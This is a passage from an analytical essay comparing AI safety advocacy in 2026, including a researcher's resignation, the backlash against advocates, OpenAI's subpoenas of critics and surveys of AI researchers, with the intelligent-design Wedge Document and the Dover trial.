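Goertzel thought Coxon had "probably" timed his resignation for maximum effect, and Wang emphasized that the open letter came only a week after the disclosure of the break-in. A week is a short time to collect 1,300 signatures. The organizers may have started work on the letter before the break-in, or they may have had a good mailing list and a very receptive audience. Either way, advocacy groups of all kinds prepare for events that will make people listen, and flood-defence campaigns are not accused of conspiracy for speaking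 up after a flood. Coxon lost stock options by resigning when he did, which counts against greed as a motive but is consistent with a wish to attract attention.

Two days after the resignation, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert offered a more innocent explanation in *One resignation turned the embers of AI fear into a wildfire* (2026). He compared earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground, which the Hugging Face break-in and a run of striking AI results had since dried out. He thought Coxon had stumbled into this "totally unaware of what was going to come". Like Sacks, Lambert was guessing about Coxon's state of mind. But his account explains why this resignation spread so much further than that of Leike, who had also broken publicly with a leading company. A publicity plan would not explain that very well, because nobody can guarantee 169 million views.

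The Pirate Wires report is more serious because Coxon had specifically denied working with any third-party organizations. Pirate Wires wrote on September 24 that DEY., a public relations firm whose clients include many prominent AI safety advocates, was booking his interviews. It added that the firm had booked Nate Soares in advance for interviews that overlapped with Coxon's announcement. The version on the conservative forum is a copy of a Pirate Wires post on X promoting a story by one of its reporters. The reporter relied on unnamed "familiar sources", and the claim about Soares came from a single source described as having direct knowledge. Everyone who repeats the story is therefore relying on a few anonymous people.

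They may be telling the truth. A man whose posts reach a hundred million people in a day will need help handling inquiries, and a firm that already represented people in his field would be an obvious choice. His denial was accurate if DEY. began helping him after he made it, but he misled the public if the firm was already working for him. The claim about Soares matters more, since booking him ahead of time would mean the firm knew what was coming. That would support Sacks's suggestion of orchestration much better than a scholarship from 2022 does.

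Even then, Coxon would have concealed help with publicity, not his aim, which he announced in the posts and repeated on national television. He also told *Time* that he hoped to work on public communication in the style of the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts about AI.

### Who was making the accusations

Tyler Johnston (2026) wondered whether the backlash against AI safety advocates was itself a campaign. For *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, published on September 25, he used AI tools and keyword searches to collect more than 10,000 tweets and identify dozens of accounts that were promoting the case against the advocates. He sorted their posts into nine lines of attack, including that EA was a "doomer cult", that AI safety belonged to the "woke left", that METR was untrustworthy, and that existing liability law made new regulation unnecessary. He then plotted how often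 the accounts used each line each day.

All nine had long existed, and each rose sharply just after Coxon resigned. Many of the most active accounts had links to the AI industry or the government. They included two industry-affiliated political groups, Leading the Future and Innovation Council Action; Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that funds some of this political work; the *All-In* podcast; and the White House. Johnston concluded that "the accusation fits the accusers just as much as it fits their targets".

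Johnston's evidence for this is about as good as Wang's. It establishes ties and timing, but he chose the accounts because they were promoting the narrative, so he can't tell how large a share of all the criticism they produced. Criticism could also have risen suddenly after a huge news story because many people independently became annoyed. He did not count tweets on the other side in the same way, though he acknowledged that well-funded groups were promoting warnings about AI. To his credit, he reported that some of the heaviest posters had no known connection to the industry, including Mike Adams, who calls himself the "Health Ranger", and Jim Stewartson, a critic on the left who dismissed the fears as industry hype.

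Johnston also has a stake in the dispute, because he belongs to the movement under attack. He founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns for AI companies to keep their safety promises. His involvement is a reason to check how he chose his accounts and keywords, but it doesn't cast doubt on the fact that Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI.

Sacks has interests too. According to *Wall Street Journal Reports Officials Researched David Sacks* (Kaloi, 2026), the *Journal* reported in mid-September that Trump officials had privately looked into whether he could profit from blocking AI regulation. This suggests that even people in the administration wondered about his motives, though it doesn't show that he stood to profit. Goertzel has built his career on developing the technology that Coxon wants to slow down.

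### Signs of effect

The accusers had the most success with the White House. *What you need to know about the AI guardrails debate* (Hallas, 2026) reported on September 14 that Trump had largely dismissed the concerns as fearmongering. He posted that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX", and the White House reposted a Pentagon account's message that America wanted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Curi and Caputo found that Trump's allies saw Amodei as an easy target because of his politics and his focus on safety. But officials had been wary of him for months before the memo existed, so it probably gave the White House better arguments for a dislike it already had. When some of Anthropic's staff had asked about a meeting with the president, officials had advised against it because, as one put it, "Dario's a little too weird" for Trump.

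Some Democrats were hostile as well. One Democratic donor, who had invested in an AI company, told Axios that effective altruists' beliefs were "crazy" and "dangerous", and that their claims about AI safety were false.

Advocates of a slowdown made large gains in the same weeks. Polling by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic firm, suggested that AI's importance to the public had risen more in one week than in the previous year. This is evidence that the warnings reached the public, but not that they convinced it. The polling also can't show whether the attacks on EA had any effect, because the resignation and the backlash happened at almost the same time. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk all called for slower development, and lawmakers in both parties took up regulation. Trump's allies were therefore attacking Amodei for a position that several of his main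 competitors now shared.

Both sides also had campaign money. Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. In February 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leaders had signed the same extinction statement, were connected to opposite sides of the fight over regulation, which counts against the idea that a single network controls the whole debate.

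This money was available for the November midterm elections, and Curi and Caputo described the attacks on Amodei as part of the same political season. Elections are a crude measure of whether the accusations worked, because voters choose between candidates who differ on prices, immigration and the president, and most voters will never have heard of DEY or *Pacing the Frontier*.

Trump's own position softened a little before the vote. By October 6 he had a voluntary AI safety accord, and the comedian Jon Stewart was mocking it on *The Daily Show* for letting AI companies regulate themselves, according to IBTimes UK's *Jon Stewart Mocks Trump Strategy on AI Self-Regulation* (2026).

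## Where the comparison with AI safety holds and where it fails

Nobody appears to have compared the Wedge Document with AI safety advocacy in print. The nearest thing is Gleiberman's accusation in *Effective Altruism* that effective altruism (EA) is a "Trojan horse" for transhumanism, the project of using technology to remake human beings. By her account, EA's leaders first presented transhumanism as humanitarian aid and later as protection against existential risk. Barbara Forrest and Paul Gross had used the same image in the title of their book on intelligent design. The five conditions below are therefore original analysis based on the facts of the Dover case.

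### Five conditions that came together at Dover

Exposure cost intelligent design very little for more than six years after the leak, and then a great deal within a few months. Five circumstances account for most of the difference:

- **A record in the advocates' own words.** The parents' lawyers had the Wedge Document, the drafts of *Pandas* and witnesses to what board members had said in public. Jones didn't have to take an opponent's word for what anybody wanted.
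- **A public statement that the record contradicted.** The board told the court that it wanted better science teaching, and two of its members gave false testimony about the sixty books.
- **A goal that disqualified the proposal.** Under the purpose test, a religious purpose was enough to make the policy unconstitutional, however mild its wording.
- **A body that could compel evidence and had to rule.** Ohio's state board could listen to the critics and vote as it had intended. Jones could make people hand over documents and answer under oath, and then he had to decide.
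- **Weak independent support for the public claim.** Good science would have been the Dover board's best defence, and it had almost none.

The legal rule mattered most, because without it a judge would have had no reason to consider the other conditions. But one case can't show that all five are necessary. Baylor University stripped William Dembski's center of its name even though no court was involved and no law prohibited the center. Exposure can hurt a campaign in many ways, and the harm in Dover was unusually severe.

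### What AI safety advocates have written down

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) links to a 62-page record of a strategy discussion from October 2013. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Dario Amodei took part, though Amodei did not work in technology at the time and would not found Anthropic for years. In one way the record is the closest thing the AI safety movement has to the Wedge Document, since it shows members of a small group discussing among themselves how to get what they want. But the group published this record itself, whereas the Wedge Document reached the web because Matt Duss kept a photocopy.

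Other records stayed private for longer. In 2017 Amodei, by then at OpenAI, hired Page Hedley as an adviser on policy and ethics. According to a *New Yorker* account that Alexander quotes, Hedley gave the company's executives a presentation on how to avoid a "catastrophic" arms race, suggesting a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body like NATO. Nine years later Hedley's organization supported the open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI development. An opponent looking for a secret agenda would find that his private case in 2017 was similar to the public one.

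Some people in AI are reportedly more candid in private than in public. In the thread announcing his resignation from Anthropic, which Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces in part, Jacob Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear when they talk to him. Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour reported much the same about policy workers in 2023. Neither report includes a count, but if they are even roughly right, a leak or a lawsuit could expose some people's blunter opinions in emails and chat logs. Like the Discovery Institute before 1999, AI safety advocates vary their emphasis by audience, and one of them has probably put the franker version in writing.

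AI safety advocates who avoid talking about extinction have partly innocent reasons. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* notes that "it can be difficult to voice concerns" about the most severe risks, and its single sentence is meant to make this easier. People are embarrassed to sound like science fiction. Phillip Johnson had a similar reason for advising his allies to leave out the Bible. The Center for AI Safety instead got several hundred well-known people to state the embarrassing concern together in public. A leaked email about extinction would do much less damage to someone who had signed than to someone who had told reporters that the risks were under control, because the signer's concern was already public.

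### "We certainly are not concealing these views"

The Discovery Institute also said that it had been open about its goals. In its reply to critics, it called its program "highly and intentionally public", pointed out that Johnson had published a book about the wedge in 2000, and added, "We certainly are not concealing these views." This was largely true but not a complete answer, because a school official who had heard only the scientific case would have had to look for the rest. Whether a goal is concealed depends on what decision-makers can be expected to know. An AI safety advocate who has hidden his wish for a halt from a legislator can't excuse himself by pointing to a forum post from 2016 in which he stated it.

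The better defence is that the stronger aim is now very hard to miss. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues openly for halting the race to superintelligence through "global coordination encompassing all relevant companies and governments". It also collects statements by the heads of AI companies. Amodei has put the chance of something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10% to 25%, and Sam Altman has called superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Yudkowsky asked for a shutdown in *Time*, and Coxon's thread had 169 million views. A member of Congress who follows the news will have heard that some of these people want to stop AI development, whereas very few school officials in 2004 could have said what the Wedge Document was.

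But the legislator can learn from the movement's published writings only what some people in it want. AI safety advocates disagree about remedies, and she needs to know which ones the adviser in her office supports. Wide publication is therefore a good answer to a charge of conspiracy, but a rather poor one to a charge that a particular adviser was evasive.

The movement's changes of name also contrast with the drafts of *Pandas*. In a hostile essay, *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) reports that most members first called their cause "AI safety". They switched to "AI alignment" when people with smaller worries began to use the first name, but outsiders took over the new one too. Yudkowsky then proposed "AI Notkilleveryoneism". He wanted a name that put the alarming part first, whereas the editors of *Pandas* had chosen a term that sounded less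 religious than the old one. His proposal didn't catch on, and many advocates still say "AI safety", which a busy legislator could easily take to mean something like car safety.

### One member's conduct

At Dover, the movement and the school board were each harmed by what the other had done. Jones used the Wedge Document to interpret the board's policy, although the people behind the policy swore they had never heard of the document. The institute received a federal ruling against its theory in a case that two board members had made much worse by lying.

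AI safety advocates already have this problem. The memo that went around the White House in September 2026 mentioned Sam Bankman-Fried, who had nothing to do with incident reporting or laboratory safety rules. Landau-Taylor lists the Center for AI Safety, Palisade Research, Pause AI and several other groups as a single lobby. He also puts Anthropic in the same coalition because of its founders' family ties and a $500 million investment from Bankman-Fried's company. A legislator who had read his essay might assume that a visitor from any of these groups shares the goal that Pause AI states openly in its name.

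The AI safety coalition includes both Anthropic and people who would like to shut Anthropic down, so it is not carrying out one plan. But listeners can become wary of its members without believing that they share a plan. The endorsement test required Jones to ask how an informed observer would interpret the policy's origins, and legislators also consider where a proposal comes from, though no legal test requires it. If one well-known advocate turns out to have lied to a committee, legislators will be less receptive to the next, even if the two advocates have never met.

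### Is a halt a different kind of goal?

The Discovery Institute's public case was about fossils and bacteria, but its Center's goals included a theistic understanding of nature and a shift in opinion on abortion. Those goals did not follow from the scientific claims, since a biologist could accept everything Michael Behe wrote about the flagellum without sharing any of them.

An adviser who asks for incident reporting but would prefer a halt usually favors both because of one worry, that AI systems will do serious harm and nobody will be able to stop them. He wants more done about it than he is asking for. Similarly, doctors who would be glad to see cigarettes disappear have campaigned for health warnings on the packet. A smoker who learns that her doctor holds this view has not discovered a second agenda, and she might have guessed it from the campaign.

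Critics can reasonably reply that a halt and a reporting rule are different policies, whatever the worry behind them. A reporting rule means some paperwork and some embarrassment for a company. A halt would stop the development of a technology from which many people expect new medicines and higher incomes, and it would need enforcement in countries that might not want it. A voter could easily favour one and detest the other. According to Landau-Taylor, most of the coalition considers a halt "desirable but impractical to achieve" and pursues "onerous regulations" in order to slow AI research down. If he is right, some advocates value the smaller measures mainly as a substitute for a halt or a step towards one. The wedge metaphor fits this rather well, since a wedge is meant to go in thin end first.

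Voters have a legitimate interest in the motives of the people who design a new reporting office. What the office does in five years will depend partly on who its staff and advisers are, so a legislator can reasonably ask whether its designers hope it will one day close the laboratories. Sarkar and Young made the same kind of argument about intelligent design in real classrooms.

But the objection has two limits. First, a halt would normally need a new law, which legislators would have to debate and pass in the open. Second, incident reports might undermine the case for a halt. If companies filed reports for three years and nearly all of them concerned minor faults that engineers fixed the same day, the adviser would have helped to produce the best evidence against his own larger aim. The Dover policy could not have produced evidence against its supporters' aim in this way, because administrators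 read out a statement and refused to take questions.

Comparing a law's stated purpose with what it does, as Justice Brennan did, also helps to distinguish a modest bill from a disguised one. A bill that requires companies to tell the government about serious incidents does what its sponsors say, but one that required them to report every wrong answer from a chatbot, and to suspend all training until an official had reviewed each report, would in practice halt training. If the sponsor of such a bill had written privately that he wanted a halt, his opponents would be right to quote him.

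Some critics claim that advocates have a different kind of goal. If Gleiberman is right, people who talk about protecting humanity really hope to transform it, and a voter who learned this could feel deceived, much as a parent in Dover might have. Many advocates do think that well-designed superintelligence could bring enormous benefits, but that hope gives them an ordinary reason to want the technology made safe first. To prove the charge against a particular proposal, a critic would need to show that its sponsors wanted it for the sake of transhumanism and would otherwise have dropped it.

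In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) suspects that company executives have a commercial motive for talking about extinction. He argues that they do it to distract politicians from present harms, such as discrimination and deepfakes, and to suggest that only they can control what they have built. He notes that some executives, including Elon Musk, signed the March 2023 call for a moratorium, but none of them observed one. He also points out that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the language of extinction in September 2023 and praised the companies' voluntary rules moments later. A hidden commercial aim would resemble Dover more closely than a hidden wish for a halt, because profit is a different kind of goal from safety. But Kayser-Bril has no equivalent of the Wedge Document, and he thinks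 it more likely that each chief executive saw how well the story worked than that they met in secret.

Alexander answers this accusation by pointing out that Amodei was discussing the danger from superintelligence in 2013, when he had no company to protect, and talked about the risk of an arms race on a podcast in 2017, when he was an ordinary employee of OpenAI. This is good evidence that Amodei is sincere, but it is weaker evidence about other executives, and it doesn't rule out that the warnings have also been useful to the companies. Kayser-Bril thinks the talk of extinction protects the AI industry, while Landau-Taylor thinks it is meant to cripple the industry, so they can't both be right about the same people.

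### No law against the motive

American law has no equivalent of the Establishment Clause for laws motivated by fear of extinction. Congress may pass a law because its members are afraid of AI, and it could openly consider a halt if enough of them wanted one. An adviser's preference for a halt therefore can't invalidate a reporting law the way a religious purpose invalidated the Dover policy. Like Scalia's law to feed the hungry, the reporting law is valid whatever its sponsors' motives.

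If an opponent obtained the adviser's private email and read it aloud in the legislature, the bill would be as lawful as before, and the opponent would still have to persuade people to vote against it. This is much closer to Ohio in 2004 than to Dover in 2005. In Ohio, the state board approved its lesson plan even though critics had told it about the Discovery Institute's agenda.

Like a court, a congressional committee can summon witnesses and demand documents. But it doesn't have to reach a verdict, and most bills die because nobody brings them to a vote. If an adviser's private views came out in a hearing, the bill he supported would probably never reach a vote, and there would be no ruling for opponents to quote against his allies for the next twenty years.

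### What compelled evidence has produced so far

OpenAI has already tried to use a lawsuit to find out what AI safety advocates might be hiding. In 2025, Elon Musk was suing the company over its move away from its original nonprofit structure. Encode, a nonprofit with three full-time employees, had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments. OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and several other small groups that had criticized the restructuring. The company's lawyer Ann O'Leary said the aim was to expose conflicts of interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*.

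*OpenAI #15*, by the blogger thezvi, reprints the requests along with statements from both sides. A sheriff's deputy delivered the papers to Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, as he and his wife were sitting down to dinner. OpenAI wanted any evidence that Musk or Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, had helped to create, fund or direct Encode. It also wanted the names of all Encode's funders and every document about SB 53, a California bill on transparency and whistleblowers at large AI companies. The legislature was still debating the bill. Calvin took the request for documents to cover his private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees.

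Tyler Johnston, who later investigated the backlash against AI safety advocates, had a similar visit in Oklahoma. His group, the Midas Project, received a nearly identical subpoena, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*. Johnston said that neither he nor his group had any part in Musk's case. He would have been happy to say that Musk did not fund him, but OpenAI asked for what amounted to a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had talked to about the restructuring.

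Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, defended the subpoenas as routine. He said that Encode had not fully disclosed its funding, that a safety group siding with Musk raised legitimate questions, and that lawyers normally ask for "all" documents before negotiating what the other side will produce. Lawyers do this, but a request about a state bill was a strange way to look for ties to Musk. Calvin thought the company was trying to intimidate its critics while the legislature was considering the bill.

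The subpoenas seem to have produced very little. Calvin said that no communications with Musk existed, that Encode had objected to handing over the rest, and that OpenAI never replied to the objection. Kwon similarly said that Encode's lawyers had denied having some of the materials and refused to provide others, that the period for collecting evidence was over, and that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered. He cited no document supporting the suspicion about Musk. Because Encode refused, nobody outside the group can be certain what its files contain. But Calvin would have been foolish to lie about Musk, since OpenAI could demand any such messages from Musk himself.

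The drafts of *Pandas* also came from an organization that was not a party to the case, but they were central to Jones's decision on whether intelligent design was religious. Encode's messages about a state bill had little bearing on whether OpenAI had wronged Musk. The blogger, who called his analysis amateur, thought several of the requests also violated associational privilege, the First Amendment's protection for the internal affairs of private groups. Advocates can't rely on this privilege completely, but it makes their membership lists and strategy emails harder to obtain than the drafts of a schoolbook.

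Musk's lawsuit brought out private papers belonging to OpenAI's founders. In October 2025 a judge ordered Ilya Sutskever to hand over a memo by Greg Brockman (MLex, *OpenAI co-founder must turn over secretive 'Brockman memo,' US judge says*, 2025). Brockman's personal journal also came to light, and in March 2026 another judge ordered OpenAI to produce it for the plaintiffs in separate copyright cases (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes*, 2026). Despite the journal, a jury rejected Musk's $150 billion claim two months later (Tabios, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026).

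These disputes show that courts can obtain the private writings of people in AI, especially those who run the companies. Advocates who file briefs or join lawsuits should expect someone to ask for theirs. No court has yet had to decide whether a hidden wish to halt AI makes a milder proposal unlawful, and it is hard to see under which law the question would arise.

### How much support the experts give

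By 2005 biologists had examined the arguments for intelligent design and rejected them almost unanimously. AI researchers are divided about the danger from AI, but a large share of them take it seriously.

Advocates most often cite figures from a survey series led by Katja Grace. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the 2024 round, whose respondents had all published at leading AI venues. According to Alexander, over half of them saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". He adds that 72% wanted safety research to get more priority and that most were academics with no company affiliation. In the 2023 round, which had 2,778 respondents, between 38% and 51% gave a chance of at least 10%, depending on the question's wording.

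O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) object to this approach in *What are AI researchers worried about?*. They point out that the organization behind the series has a particular interest in existential risk, and they think asking researchers for probabilities treats them as prophets and conceals their uncertainty. AI Impacts' *FAQ* answers that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the survey's methods.

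O'Donovan and colleagues ran a survey in the summer of 2024 and analysed replies from 4,260 people who had published AI papers. They asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let people answer in their own words. Only 3% named existential risk, and another 4% named problems of alignment and control. The most common answer was malicious use, at 11%. 87% thought that AI's benefits matched or outweighed its risks.

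These results conflict less than they seem to, because the surveys asked different questions. Grace's team asked how likely a disaster was, and O'Donovan's asked what worried people most. In the 2023 round of Grace's survey, 68% thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad one. Many also expected the most capable systems to be decades away, and people tend to worry about what is happening now. But someone who firmly believed in a 10% chance of extinction would surely mention it when asked for their greatest worry, so some of the researchers who gave Grace that number probably weren't very confident in it.

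AI has advanced enormously since the summer of 2024, so both surveys are out of date. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The result is striking, but "slowing or stopping" covers everything from a longer testing period to a permanent ban.

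*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports how 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of the 24 a more than 10% chance of catastrophic results by 2030 if the world carried on as usual. Even with practical safeguards, they put five risks above 10%, including dangerous capabilities and the use of AI for weapons and cyberattacks. However, the definition of a catastrophe included a financial loss of more than $100 billion, which is far less severe than extinction.

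Alexander also relies on famous names. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award for their work on deep learning, now warn the public about AI. Alexander describes them as unaffiliated with any major AI company, though Hinton worked at Google until 2023. The third winner, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company and says he isn't worried.

Landau-Taylor dismisses this sort of support as the "loose vibes and intuitions" of technologists who happen to agree with the movement. He was writing about predictions of when superintelligence will arrive, but his complaint has some merit here. Nobody can test a forecast of extinction the way Kenneth Miller could test Behe's claim about blood clotting. A survey shows what researchers believe, and they could all be wrong. The surveys also support the worry much better than they support any particular remedy.

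An advocate of incident reporting has a much easier job than Behe had at Dover, where even the modest public claim failed under questioning. The advocate only has to show that AI systems sometimes do serious damage that nobody intended, not that AI might kill everyone, and OpenAI and Hugging Face announced an example themselves in July 2026. That public claim would hold even if the advocate's private fear were unfounded.

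### The adviser and the senator

A hypothetical adviser believes that governments should stop companies from developing more powerful AI. He says so in an email to a colleague, adding that incident reporting is the most anyone can get this year. He then recommends that a state senator support a bill requiring companies to report serious incidents within three days. He thinks the bill is worth having in any case. A year after it passes, the email becomes public in a lawsuit.

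The story doesn't resemble what went wrong at Dover if the senator had asked him directly whether he wanted to stop AI altogether, and he had said yes and explained why he would still like to have the reports. In that case, she would learn nothing new from the email. She might have trusted him less after his answer, or even decided against the bill, but she would have done so knowing what he wanted. Bruce Chapman did the same when a reporter asked him about God and he replied, "Of course that's the implication."

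In another version, she never asked his view and he never raised it. His email contradicts nothing he told her. The Discovery Institute acted similarly when it talked to school officials about the fossil record and to donors about God. How badly he treated her depends on how he introduced himself. If he came from a group known for wanting a pause, she could have guessed his view. If he came as a neutral engineer, his silence probably led her to give his examples more weight than she would have if she had known. But she could read the bill and look up the incidents, so she was in a much better position than the pupils at Dover.

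In the worst version, the senator asked the adviser whether he wanted a halt, and he said no. This is the version that resembles Dover, though his conduct is closer to the school board's than to the institute's. He gave her a false answer because the truth might have changed her vote, and a document in his own words proves it. William Buckingham and Alan Bonsell did much the same when the parents' lawyers asked them where the books had come from. The senator will now wonder whether the adviser also exaggerated the incidents he described. She may ask his colleagues whether they want a halt, including those who have always answered that question honestly.

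Even then, two of the conditions present in Dover are missing. No judge will strike down the legislator's law because of what the adviser wanted, and AI systems will go on causing incidents worth reporting. She can keep the law and stop consulting him, whereas the Dover board lost both its policy and its reputation.

Real conversations are often less clear than these. If the adviser says, "I'm only here to talk about this bill," he has avoided the question, but the senator can see that and draw her own conclusion. If he says, "Nobody is proposing a halt," he might mean only that the bill doesn't contain one, which is true, but he would still be trying to make her believe something false about himself. He would have a hard time explaining the difference to her once she had read the email.
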